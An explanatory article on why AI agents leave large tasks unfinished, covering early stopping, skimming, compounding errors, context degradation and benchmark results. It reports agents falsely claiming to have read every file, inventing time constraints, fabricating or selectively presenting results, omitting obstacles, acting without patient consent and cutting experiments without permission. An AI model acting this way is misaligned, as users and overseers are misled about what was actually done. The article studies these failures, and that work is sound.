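# Why a single AI agent cuts corners on large tasks, and whether splitting the work among several agents helps

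## What does it mean for an AI agent to cut corners?

An AI agent cuts corners when it skips or skimps on parts of a large task that the same model does properly when given those parts alone. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a clear case that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described to *Fortune* in July 2026. A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through each of 80 files, flag the issues and fix what it could. Claude Code said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

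That story is second-hand and involves one user, but researchers have since recorded much the same behavior under controlled conditions. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review collections of files and logged every action. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had 240 files of mathematical proofs to check. It opened one file, told the user it had read all 240 in full, and flagged none of the three errors the researchers had planted.

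### How an agent works through a large task

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. If each of the 80 files were 3,000 tokens long, together they would come to 240,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. The eight proprietary models that Smyth and colleagues tested have windows of between 500,000 and about a million tokens, so all 80 files would fit in any of them.

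The context load is the number of tokens in the model's context at a given step. It starts small, with the instructions and a list of file names, and grows with every file the model opens, because the file's text stays in the context along with the model's notes and edits. In this example, the load is a little over 33,000 tokens after 11 files and over 240,000 after 80. Context degradation is a rise in the model's error rate as the load grows. Anthropic tells developers that a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens increases, even well before the context window is full.

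An agent is a model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening file 12, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the context. Then the model chooses again. Claude Code, for example, is a harness around Anthropic's Claude models. The model also chooses when to stop, usually by writing a final message or calling a tool with a name like "finish". A harness could keep its own count of the 80 files and continue the run if the model stops at 11, but unless someone has built in such a check, the run ends when the model stops.

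When the load nears the limit of the window, many harnesses use compaction, replacing the earlier parts of the context with a summary so that the same agent can continue. The text of files 1 to 50 might shrink to a page of findings. Another way to keep the load down is to use subagents, separate runs of a model that each start with a fresh context and take one part of the task, perhaps ten files each. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a plain program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each subagent returns its findings in a handoff, usually a summary, which can lose detail just as compaction can. A team may also include a verifier, whose only job is to check another agent's work, for instance by reopening some of the files. Because a team tends to use more tokens than one agent, testing whether the splitting itself helps requires an equal-budget comparison,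 in which both are allowed the same number of tokens.

### The forms it takes

The simplest form is early stopping, in which the agent ends the run with required work unfinished and budget left. Anthropic's article *A harness for every task* (2 June 2026) calls this "agentic laziness" and recommends workflows of several subagents as a remedy. It defines the term as Claude stopping before it finishes a complex, multi-part task and declaring the job done after partial progress. Its example is a security review in which Claude addresses 35 of the 50 items.

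The definition requires an agent both to stop early and to declare the task finished, but an agent can do the first without the second. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on scientific research tasks, includes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds, having sketched a hypothesis but written no experiment code. Nearly all of the work was missing, but the model's closing message was accurate, since it claimed only that the model had completed the ideation stage and was ready for the next instruction.

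An agent may also leave work unfinished because it has used up its allowance, which is different from cutting corners. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act as patient advocates, therefore counts runs in which the agent calls "finish" too soon separately from runs that hit the limit of 150 actions. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents write whole code repositories from a description, likewise separates agents that never call "finish" from agents that terminate early, which it defines as within 100 turns. This cut-off is rough, because it would not count an agent that stopped at turn 150 with half the repository missing.

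Skimming is harder to spot, because the agent touches every part of the task but reads or checks some parts too little. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent's context, and they separately measured the share of all such lines that reached it. Coverage is the share of the required items that the agent actually dealt with. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proof files but read only 57% of the lines, so its coverage was complete by the first measure but not by the second. The agent told the user that it had read all 240 files. It found all three planted errors, but if they had been in the other 43% of the lines, nothing in its report would have warned the user.

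An agent can also work through every item but ignore a stated constraint, for example by fixing each file without running the tests that the user asked for after each fix. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, reports cases of agents ignoring developers' explicit conditions, such as an instruction to mark a task done only after the developer had approved it. Ignoring a constraint counts as cutting corners only when it reduces the work, so one agent that turned a minimal database change into a full migration was not cutting corners.

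An agent can lose a constraint when its context is compacted into a summary. Anthropic calls an agent's gradual departure from its original objective over many turns "goal drift", and notes that each summary may omit an edge case or an instruction not to do something. Tang and colleagues distinguish context loss, where the constraint is no longer available to the model, from a failure to follow instructions, where the model ignores a constraint that is still in its context.

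Any of these may come with a false completion report, a final message saying that work was done when it was not. Smyth and colleagues sorted incomplete reviews by what the agent disclosed:

- Some agents admitted the gap. Claude Opus 5, on the same 240 proofs, wrote that it had read 74 of them line by line and that the unread ones were the main weakness of its review.
- Others left the gap out. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, and 85 of the files had never been opened.
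- Others overclaimed, like the Sonnet 5 run that opened one proof and reported 240.

Strictly speaking, only an overclaim is a false completion report, but the researchers also count omissions as misleading because an omission would leave a reader with the same wrong belief.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a closely related problem, which they call overstated completeness: the agent claims that a collection or implementation is complete when a required part is not. In one case, an agent adding a drop-down menu to a web page updated one component and announced "All changes are in place", while other controls on the page still used the old text boxes. They also stress that the quality of the work and the accuracy of the report vary independently. Another agent in their study did all of its work but miscounted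 the result, reporting 14 to-do files after adding four to an existing six.

### Inability and compounding errors

An agent working through many files may skip file 37 because it cannot do the work that file requires. We can test this by giving the same model only that file, with the same instructions. If the model then does the work properly, it cut corners in the large run. If it fails again, it lacks the ability.

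Before the main runs, Smyth and colleagues checked that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported every planted defect, and that it reported nothing after they removed the defect. They also kept every collection within the context window of every proprietary model; the largest filled 76% of the smallest window. So neither the difficulty of the defects nor a lack of context space explains why agents running those models left files unopened.

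This test is imperfect, though. When the same researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, in some runs the model certified it anyway and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if that were what the file contained. One try at an item is therefore weak evidence. A better test compares how often the model handles an item correctly when given only that item with how often it does so when the item is one of many.

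An agent may also stop early because it is unable to continue. *BABA-Bench* reports that its agents fail to complete tasks mainly because they do not find the route, even though most of the incomplete runs end with the agent calling "finish". An agent that stops because it cannot see what to do next is not cutting corners in the sense meant here, but a simple count of early finishes will include it.

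Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, applied the given-alone test to single prompts, without an agent loop. They took eight simple tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and kept only the items that every model they compared got right when given alone. They then put between 2 and 2,000 of these items into one prompt and asked for the total. With 2,000 items, every model gave the right total less than a fifth of the time.

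The task was designed so that the models could do each item, but the total has to be exactly right, and one misjudged review is usually enough to make it wrong. A model that judged each review correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 2,000 right only 13.5% of the time. Low scores on the largest tasks therefore do not by themselves show that the models took less care.

This is the arithmetic of compounding errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set it out for tasks made of many steps. Let *p* be the chance that the model gets one step right. Assume that *p* never changes, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance that all *t* steps succeed is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times:

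P(all *t* steps succeed) = *p*^*t*

With *p* = 0.99 and *t* = 100, *p*ᵗ is 0.366, so an agent that is right 99% of the time at every step completes 100 steps without an error in only 36.6% of runs, even though it does the hundredth step as carefully as the first. The chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It reaches 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

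Real agents break these assumptions in two ways. They catch some of their own mistakes, which improves the odds, but they can also become less accurate as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, a task chosen because almost every model could do one step of it nearly perfectly. The accuracy of individual steps still fell as the run went on. This fall in *p* needs an explanation beyond compounding.

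The formula is still useful as a baseline. If an agent has a 99% chance of reviewing each of 80 files correctly, the chance of a flawless review is about 45%, and the expected number of incorrectly reviewed files is 0.8. Compounding therefore predicts perhaps one or two mistakes scattered anywhere among the files, not 69 unopened files.

### Why "lazy" is a description

Users complained of lazy chatbots as early as 2023. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* that OpenAI had answered complaints about incomplete replies by saying it had not updated the model since 11 November. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" to mean cutting a response short or complying with only part of a request. They measure it with word counts and checklists of topics, and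 make no claim about what the model wanted. When they asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words. It wrote 988 after they added an instruction to be exhaustive and made its word choice slightly more random.

The same corner-cutting behaviour can have very different causes. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action instead of the best one. According to Nolan, Anthropic later attributed this to a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise, so the apparent laziness was at least partly a side effect of the company's own changes.

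Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes agents running Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped early and cited time constraints that did not exist. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, the model typically answered at once that it had not. Greenblatt does not read this as intentional sabotage, though it would look like knowing evasion in a human colleague. He suspects the model picked up these habits in training, but says that in many of the examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment (what the model is disposed to do) and how much is capability. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's final message with the log of what it opened, which requires no view about intent.

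## How often do agents leave large tasks unfinished?

In two large tests from autumn 2026, the best model on the easier test left 18% of its runs unfinished, while all models together left 99% unfinished on the harder one. The rate depends on the model, the task and what the graders count as finished. How the runs ended is more informative than the rate, because an agent that stops with most of its budget left has a different problem from one that runs out of budget.

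### Early stopping in patient-advocacy cases

*BABA-Bench* provides the most detailed count. It simulates 47 real patient-advocacy cases, in which an agent contacts patients, clinics, insurers and suppliers and has 150 actions to get everything done. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent has to confirm which replacement she needs, find out who will prescribe and pay for it, make sure it reaches her home, and schedule follow-up for her other needs. A program checks whether the agent achieved every required outcome.

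Fourteen models attempted each case three times, which gave 1,974 runs. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of them. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, 219 used up all 150 actions, and 90 ended in other ways. Agents that finished early had usually started the work, and only 3% of these runs included no action that changed the simulated world, such as submitting an order.

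The models differed a good deal in how their runs ended. Six of the 14 show the range:

| Model | Incomplete runs (of 141) | Runs that used all 150 actions | Mean steps per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 2 | 69.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 67 | 47 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87 | 0 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 0 | 67.1 |
| Inkling | 130 | 76 | 126.7 |

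GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Spark 1.2 left almost the same number of runs incomplete, but Muse Spark used all its available actions in a third of its runs, while Terra almost never ran out. A few of the runs in which Muse Spark ran out still reached every outcome. A higher action limit might help Muse Spark, but it would probably not help Gemini 3.7 Flash, which stopped with an average of more than 100 actions left.

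The brief describes the goal in prose, so the agent has to work out which outcomes it implies and who to call to reach them. An agent reviewing 80 files, by contrast, has a list to work through. Agents given such a brief might therefore stop because they can't see what to do next. To test this, the researchers gave two of the models a verified route, which is a sequence of steps known to complete the case, in the prompt. The route for the broken walker case has 27 steps.

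When given the route, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached all the required outcomes in 97% of its runs, up from 38% without it, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 98%, up from 52.5%. The researchers conclude that, for these two models, the main problem is finding the route. The agents still had to do all the work along the route, including the calls, forms and waiting, so directions should not have helped this much if the agents had been stopping early simply because the cases were long.

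That seems right, but a route also serves as a checklist. The agent can see from it what remains and when the case is over, so a route would help an agent that gives up the search too soon as well as one that searches hard and finds nothing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two failures. It also covers only two models, neither of them among the strongest.

Agents also broke procedural rules, most often by acting without a permission they needed, such as the patient's consent. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 broke at least one rule. These violations do not seem to have saved work, as corner-cutting would. Compared with a run by the same model on the same case that followed the rules, a run that broke one took six more steps on average, and it was shorter in only a third of the pairs.

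### Research projects with no time limit

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gave agents much larger tasks and set no limit on how long they could run. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and specified what each follow-up had to contain. For each one, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to produce a new paper with its own code and logs. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups.

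In early trials, the agents often ended a session before completing the submission, so the researchers relaunched each agent in the same workspace for up to five rounds, stopping earlier only if the agent judged its work complete. Even so, only one of the 135 submissions contained everything required.

This standard is strict because a single missing item fails a submission. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked some required file or record, such as the training logs for each run. If a submission needs only 90% of the items to count as complete, GPT-6 Astra completed eight of its 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed four, while no other agent completed more than one. GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

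The researchers then read 64 of the runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement, but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution when it could have fixed the problem. In 21, it cut down the task without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. These 21 runs, about a third of the sample, are the closest to corner-cutting as defined here, although nobody tested whether the agents could do the dropped experiments when given only those.

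Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent and found no meaningful association between how long a run lasted and how many of the conditions it met.

Epoch AI, a research group, has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each earned 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

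On the research tasks, Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They may have been cutting corners, or they may have been unable to tell that those attempts were weak. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better work by humans.

### Lost and altered content in repeated edits

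An agent can also return work that is complete in outline but has missing or incorrect content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this for 19 models. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music.

Every edit in the benchmark is paired with an instruction that undoes it. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the two versions, without needing a reference answer. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits in all. The documents were short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, though the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens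 of related material that it did not need.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73% and GPT 5.4 72%, an average loss of about a quarter. The average loss across all 19 models was half. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the models preserving it almost perfectly. All of these models are now several generations old, and progress had been fast. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o, released 16 months before GPT 5.4, preserved only 15%.

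Much of this comes from errors compounding. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. If every later round trip had preserved the same share, 56% would have survived all ten, and the actual figure was higher. The model therefore showed no sign of becoming more careless as the edits went on, although some edits recurred, and a model may do less new damage the second time. Each edit ran in a separate session, so the model never had its own earlier work in its context.

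About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by ten points or more, while the round trips between them were nearly perfect. Larger documents were damaged more, with GPT 5.4 preserving 91% of 1,000-token documents and 60% of 10,000-token documents. Giving the model basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help, and GPT 5.4 did slightly worse with them.

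Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after a round trip. They attributed the loss from missing elements to deletion and the rest to corruption, such as 200 grams of butter becoming 800. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it.

A model might delete text to save effort, since a shorter document takes less writing, but it can also drop a line because it loses its place. Alteration is harder to explain as saved effort, because the model has written out the whole document and got some of it wrong. For the strongest models, then, the lost quarter mainly reflects error.

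The researchers also checked for skimping, because a model that did only the easy part of an edit might earn an undeserved high score, as the edit would be easy to undo. They had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits by whether the model had attempted what the instruction asked, regardless of whether it succeeded. The models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the edits, but in 16.7% they had attempted only part. Partial attempts are therefore common enough to matter, even on short documents with a single instruction. However, the 16.7% figure can't be used to estimate how often a good model skimps, because the researchers deliberately sampled from all 19 models and every level of score. The models also answered each instruction in one turn, so they could not stop early in the way an agent can.

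### False completion reports

In *BABA-Bench*, reviewers who did not know the model or the result read the agents' closing summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. Of these, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Claims of completion were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels are somewhat uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and others had to settle the disagreements.

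The 233 false claims amount to about 22% of the incomplete runs, so most of those runs did not end with an unqualified claim of success. Many summaries listed some work as done and some as open. A false claim can also be an honest mistake, because the agent never sees the list of required outcomes.

How often agents falsely report success when they fail depends heavily on the task. *BABA-Bench* cites work by Laksh Advani on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents falsely reported success in 45 to 48% of failures when only the agent could act on the system, and in 3% when the simulated customer could act on it too.

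In 68 of the 135 submissions on the research problems in *Into the Unknown*, agents falsely claimed to have completed work. The newer models did this much less often. The judge flagged 11 of Claude Opus 5's 15 submissions but two of Claude Opus 5.5's, and four of GPT-5.6 Sol's but one of GPT-6 Astra's. The agents had received the full list of conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in the paper must be traceable to a log, so misunderstanding of the task is a less likely explanation.

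*Beyond fabrication* (2026) collects several kinds of misleading reports found in other tests of research agents. In MLR-Bench, coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Epoch AI's InnovationEval asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Agents in that test ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. They did the work, but their reports made it look more successful than it was.

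The improvement between model generations may not be steady. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, for two of OpenAI's latest models. The two models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Leaving out an obstacle is less blatant than claiming work that never happened, but it can have the same effect on a user who has to decide whether to check the work.

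### Unwillingness, inability or a lost thread

An agent that stops early may have been able to continue, may have been unable to, or may have lost track of its task. Here, "unwilling" describes only the first case and implies nothing about motive. Most of the measurements were not designed to separate the three cases, but some help distinguish them.

In *BABA-Bench*, 288 of the 1,053 incomplete runs (27%) were on cases that the same model completed in at least one of its other two attempts, so it was evidently capable of completing them. Bad luck could account for some of these failures, since one unhelpful phone call early on can send an agent in the wrong direction. The other 765 runs were on cases that the model failed all three times. This is consistent with inability, but a model that always gave up at the same point would produce the same results.

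Whether these models can find a route also depends partly on how much they think. Lowering the reasoning setting, which limits how much a model thinks before it acts, cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's completion rate from 38% to 26% and Muse Spark's from 52.5% to 44%. So some failures that look like inability would turn out to be insufficient effort if the model ran at a higher setting.

In 688 of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, the agent still had to find something, such as a fact or a document. In the other 146, the agent had all the required information and had only actions or forms left to complete. These 146 are more likely to be cases of unwillingness, although some of the agents may not have realised that a form was necessary.

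Single runs show more clearly than totals when an agent loses track of part of its task. In one run that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of method at two settings each, but its script for launching the experiments included them at only one setting. It then based a program to check for missing results on the same incomplete script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews. It had left out four planned experiments without ever deciding to skip them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed differently in another run, where it did not lose track of the task. After substantial attempts to improve its method, it acknowledged that the method still missed the target and wrote the paper anyway. Whether it could have succeeded with more work is unknown.

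Some older evidence suggests that long histories make agents lose track. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came in the middle of a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost sight of the original objective and got stuck in loops. Such forgetting probably explains less of the early stopping in *BABA-Bench*, because after every action its harness gave the agent an up-to-date file of everything it had found.

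None of this explains the 80-file review well. An agent that has opened 11 of 80 files has the names of the other 69 in front of it and only has to open the next one. Difficulty in working out what to do next, the main explanation for the unfinished patient cases, therefore explains little here or in the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues set up. A more likely cause is something that changes as the files fill the context, or a habit of stopping that the model learned in training.

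## Does a long context make a model less careful?

As its context grows, a model becomes more likely to miss things in the text and to neglect early instructions. The effect is much weaker in the best models of 2026 than in their predecessors, and it depends on the added text's content as well as its length. It can explain skimmed files and dropped instructions, but not why an agent stops after opening one file out of 240.

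### How a model weighs the text in its context

To produce its next token, a model has to draw on the tokens already in its context. The mechanism that does this is called attention. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the standard version. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this point, the key encodes what kind of information a token offers, and the value carries the information itself. The model then does the following:

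1. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. Each comparison gives a score, *z*, which is higher when the two match better.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token *j* is e^*z*(*j*) divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the tokens.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Because the weights add up to 1, every new token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose that one token matters for the next step, and that its score is 10 points higher than the score of each of the *n* other tokens. Its weight is then

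weight = 1 / (1 + *n* × e^−10)

In the 80-file example, with 3,000 tokens per file, the token's weight falls from 88% after one file to 40% after 11 files and 8% after all 80. To still have a weight of 88% after all 80 files, the token would need a lead of about 14.4 points instead of 10. Bansal and colleagues call this effect score dilution, and prove that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case.

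Real models are more complicated because they have many attention heads, each with its own queries and keys, and training can make some heads score the right token far above the others. According to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), about 1 to 2% of heads retrieve relevant passages. Models also put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of the context when nothing else matches strongly. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that, on a 4,096-token agent transcript, a model with standard training directed only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context.

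In the tests in *The First Drop of Ink*, a token from a passage resembling the right one added about 340 times as much to the sum in step 2 as a token from an unrelated passage. At that ratio, if a tenth of the surrounding text is made up of such look-alikes, they account for about 97% of what that text adds to the sum. Eighty files from one software project are likely to contain many look-alikes, since programmers reuse names and write similar functions.

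This is why text can fit in the window without helping the model much. The window only guarantees that every token gets a score. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* adds that models get less practice at connecting distant pieces of text, because short texts are more common than long ones in training data. It describes the result as a gradual decline in precision.

Bansal and colleagues looked for this decline in a task close to code review. They planted a one-line bug in a real code repository and showed small Qwen3 models between 5 and 10,000 lines of code around it. The models found the same bug much less often as the surrounding code grew. Letting them think for longer helped with short extracts but hardly at all with long ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model still reads its context through the same attention while it thinks, so if it gives the bug almost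 no weight, its thoughts will contain almost nothing about the bug.

### From "lost in the middle" to context rot

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known early study, placed the document containing an answer at different positions among other documents. Models did best when the answer was near the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024).

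Position mattered less in some later tests. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models for the company Chroma in *Context Rot* (July 2025). They hid a sentence at 11 positions in long texts and found no notable difference between the positions. Accuracy still fell as the texts grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common. Adding one sentence that resembled the hidden one lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

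The same researchers also asked 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version, even with thinking switched on. Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chat history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. With the full history, the models had to find the relevant lines, so the gap reflects the extra search as well as the extra length.

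In the simplest task, which required no search, the models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. All of them got worse as the sequence grew, and some did not attempt the task. In one attempt at 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was going to take a break and might go to the beach. This was more likely random output from a small model that had lost the pattern than a sign of laziness, since other models produced strings of dashes or fragments of unrelated web text.

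### Does length do harm by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure a model's ability to find information separately from its ability to use it. They inserted filler into short problems, between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than with no filler.

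The filler in that experiment was essays, which might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Performance still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, leaving only the gap in position between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of the two open models they tested fell by between 7.9 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

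The larger commercial models of the time mostly had smaller drops in score. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one of them. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, a drop so much larger than the others that something other than length may have caused it.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the masking result. Liu gave small models a sentence stating a secret code for a common noun, such as a river, and asked for the code after up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When that text was neutral, such as random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu masked the same text at the longest length, accuracy dropped by 46 points. Liu attributes the drop to masking itself, which creates long gaps in position that don't occur in training.

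Accuracy did fall, to between 11% and 21%, when Liu filled the context with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could separate the two effects, the rival codes caused most of the harm and statements about other nouns caused little. The share of attention left on the right sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, while the length of the text explained 2 to 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so this is a correlation, but it is what the dilution account predicts.

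The two findings are compatible, because Liu tested looking up a fact, while Du and colleagues mostly tested reasoning. Liu also found that adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut a small model's score on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%, whereas neutral text of the same length lowered it by less than two points. Some kinds of padding evidently hurt performance even when they contain no competing information.

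After an agent edits a function, its context contains both the old version and the new one, and perhaps a failed attempt in between, all of which conflict with each other. An agent that only reads files doesn't add these conflicts, so a context of the same length may do more harm in a repair task than in a review.

### Long-context scores in 2026

The newest models accept very long inputs. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

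One common test, MRCR v2, places several similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to retrieve a particular one. *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026 on the hardest version, which spreads eight such requests over a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 18.5%. Not every model with a large context window did as well as Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's model card for another early 2026 model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gives an average score of 84.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million.

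In the GraphWalks test, a model traces connections through a network described in the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, as cited by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network and is therefore a harder problem, so attention doesn't explain all of the drop.

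The 80-file review would be about 240,000 tokens, close to the shorter of the two GraphWalks lengths. At that length, the strongest models of mid-2026 still used most of what they had read. But both tests end with a question that identifies what the model should look for. An agent on file 60 of a review gets no similar reminder that the user wanted the test suite run after every fix.

### Right answers without the required line

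In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) report a small experiment showing that a model can become less likely to follow an instruction while remaining able to do the task. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, 100 arithmetic word problems, each with six operations and a whole-number answer. An instruction at the start of the context told the model to end its reply with a line giving the answer in a set format, and the word problem came at the end of the context.

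Between the two they inserted ordinary prose without any digits, presented as material from earlier in the session. The total context load ranged from 107 tokens, with no padding, to about 63,000. The model attempted the same 100 problems twice at each of five loads, which made 1,000 calls in all. The researchers counted wrong numbers and missing answer lines separately:

| Context load (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either fault |
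|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

Arithmetic accuracy did not detectably decline, though the experiment was too small to rule out a change of about four points. At the largest load, 51 of the 200 replies lacked the answer line, but 47 of those 51 still had the correct number. The missing lines were spread over 42 of the 100 problems, so a few awkward problems cannot explain them.

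The model could still do the arithmetic but had neglected part of its instructions. A program that reads only the answer line would have failed on all 51 replies, and recording only those failures would have suggested that the model had become much worse at arithmetic. An agent could similarly neglect an instruction to "run the tests after each fix" while still being able to run them.

Anchan and Sen think compliance decays when an instruction is far from the point where the model has to use it. They expect that repeating the instruction next to the problem would help, but did not test this. The arithmetic had an advantage because all the numbers it needed were at the end of the context, just before the model's reply, so the experiment does not show that models lose track of instructions faster than they lose track of facts. When Du and colleagues placed the facts far from the reply, problem-solving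 got worse too. The same gpt-oss-20b also made more errors per step as the load grew in Anchan and Sen's second experiment, which used a ledger where each step depends on earlier ones.

The pattern matters more here than the exact 25.5% rate, and there are other reasons not to apply that rate to a current coding agent. The model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and reply together. A reply cut off at the limit would also lack an answer line. The researchers had stored only the ends of the replies and saw no obvious sign of cutoffs there. The padding was also uniform, unlike the mix of code, notes and tool output that an agent accumulates.

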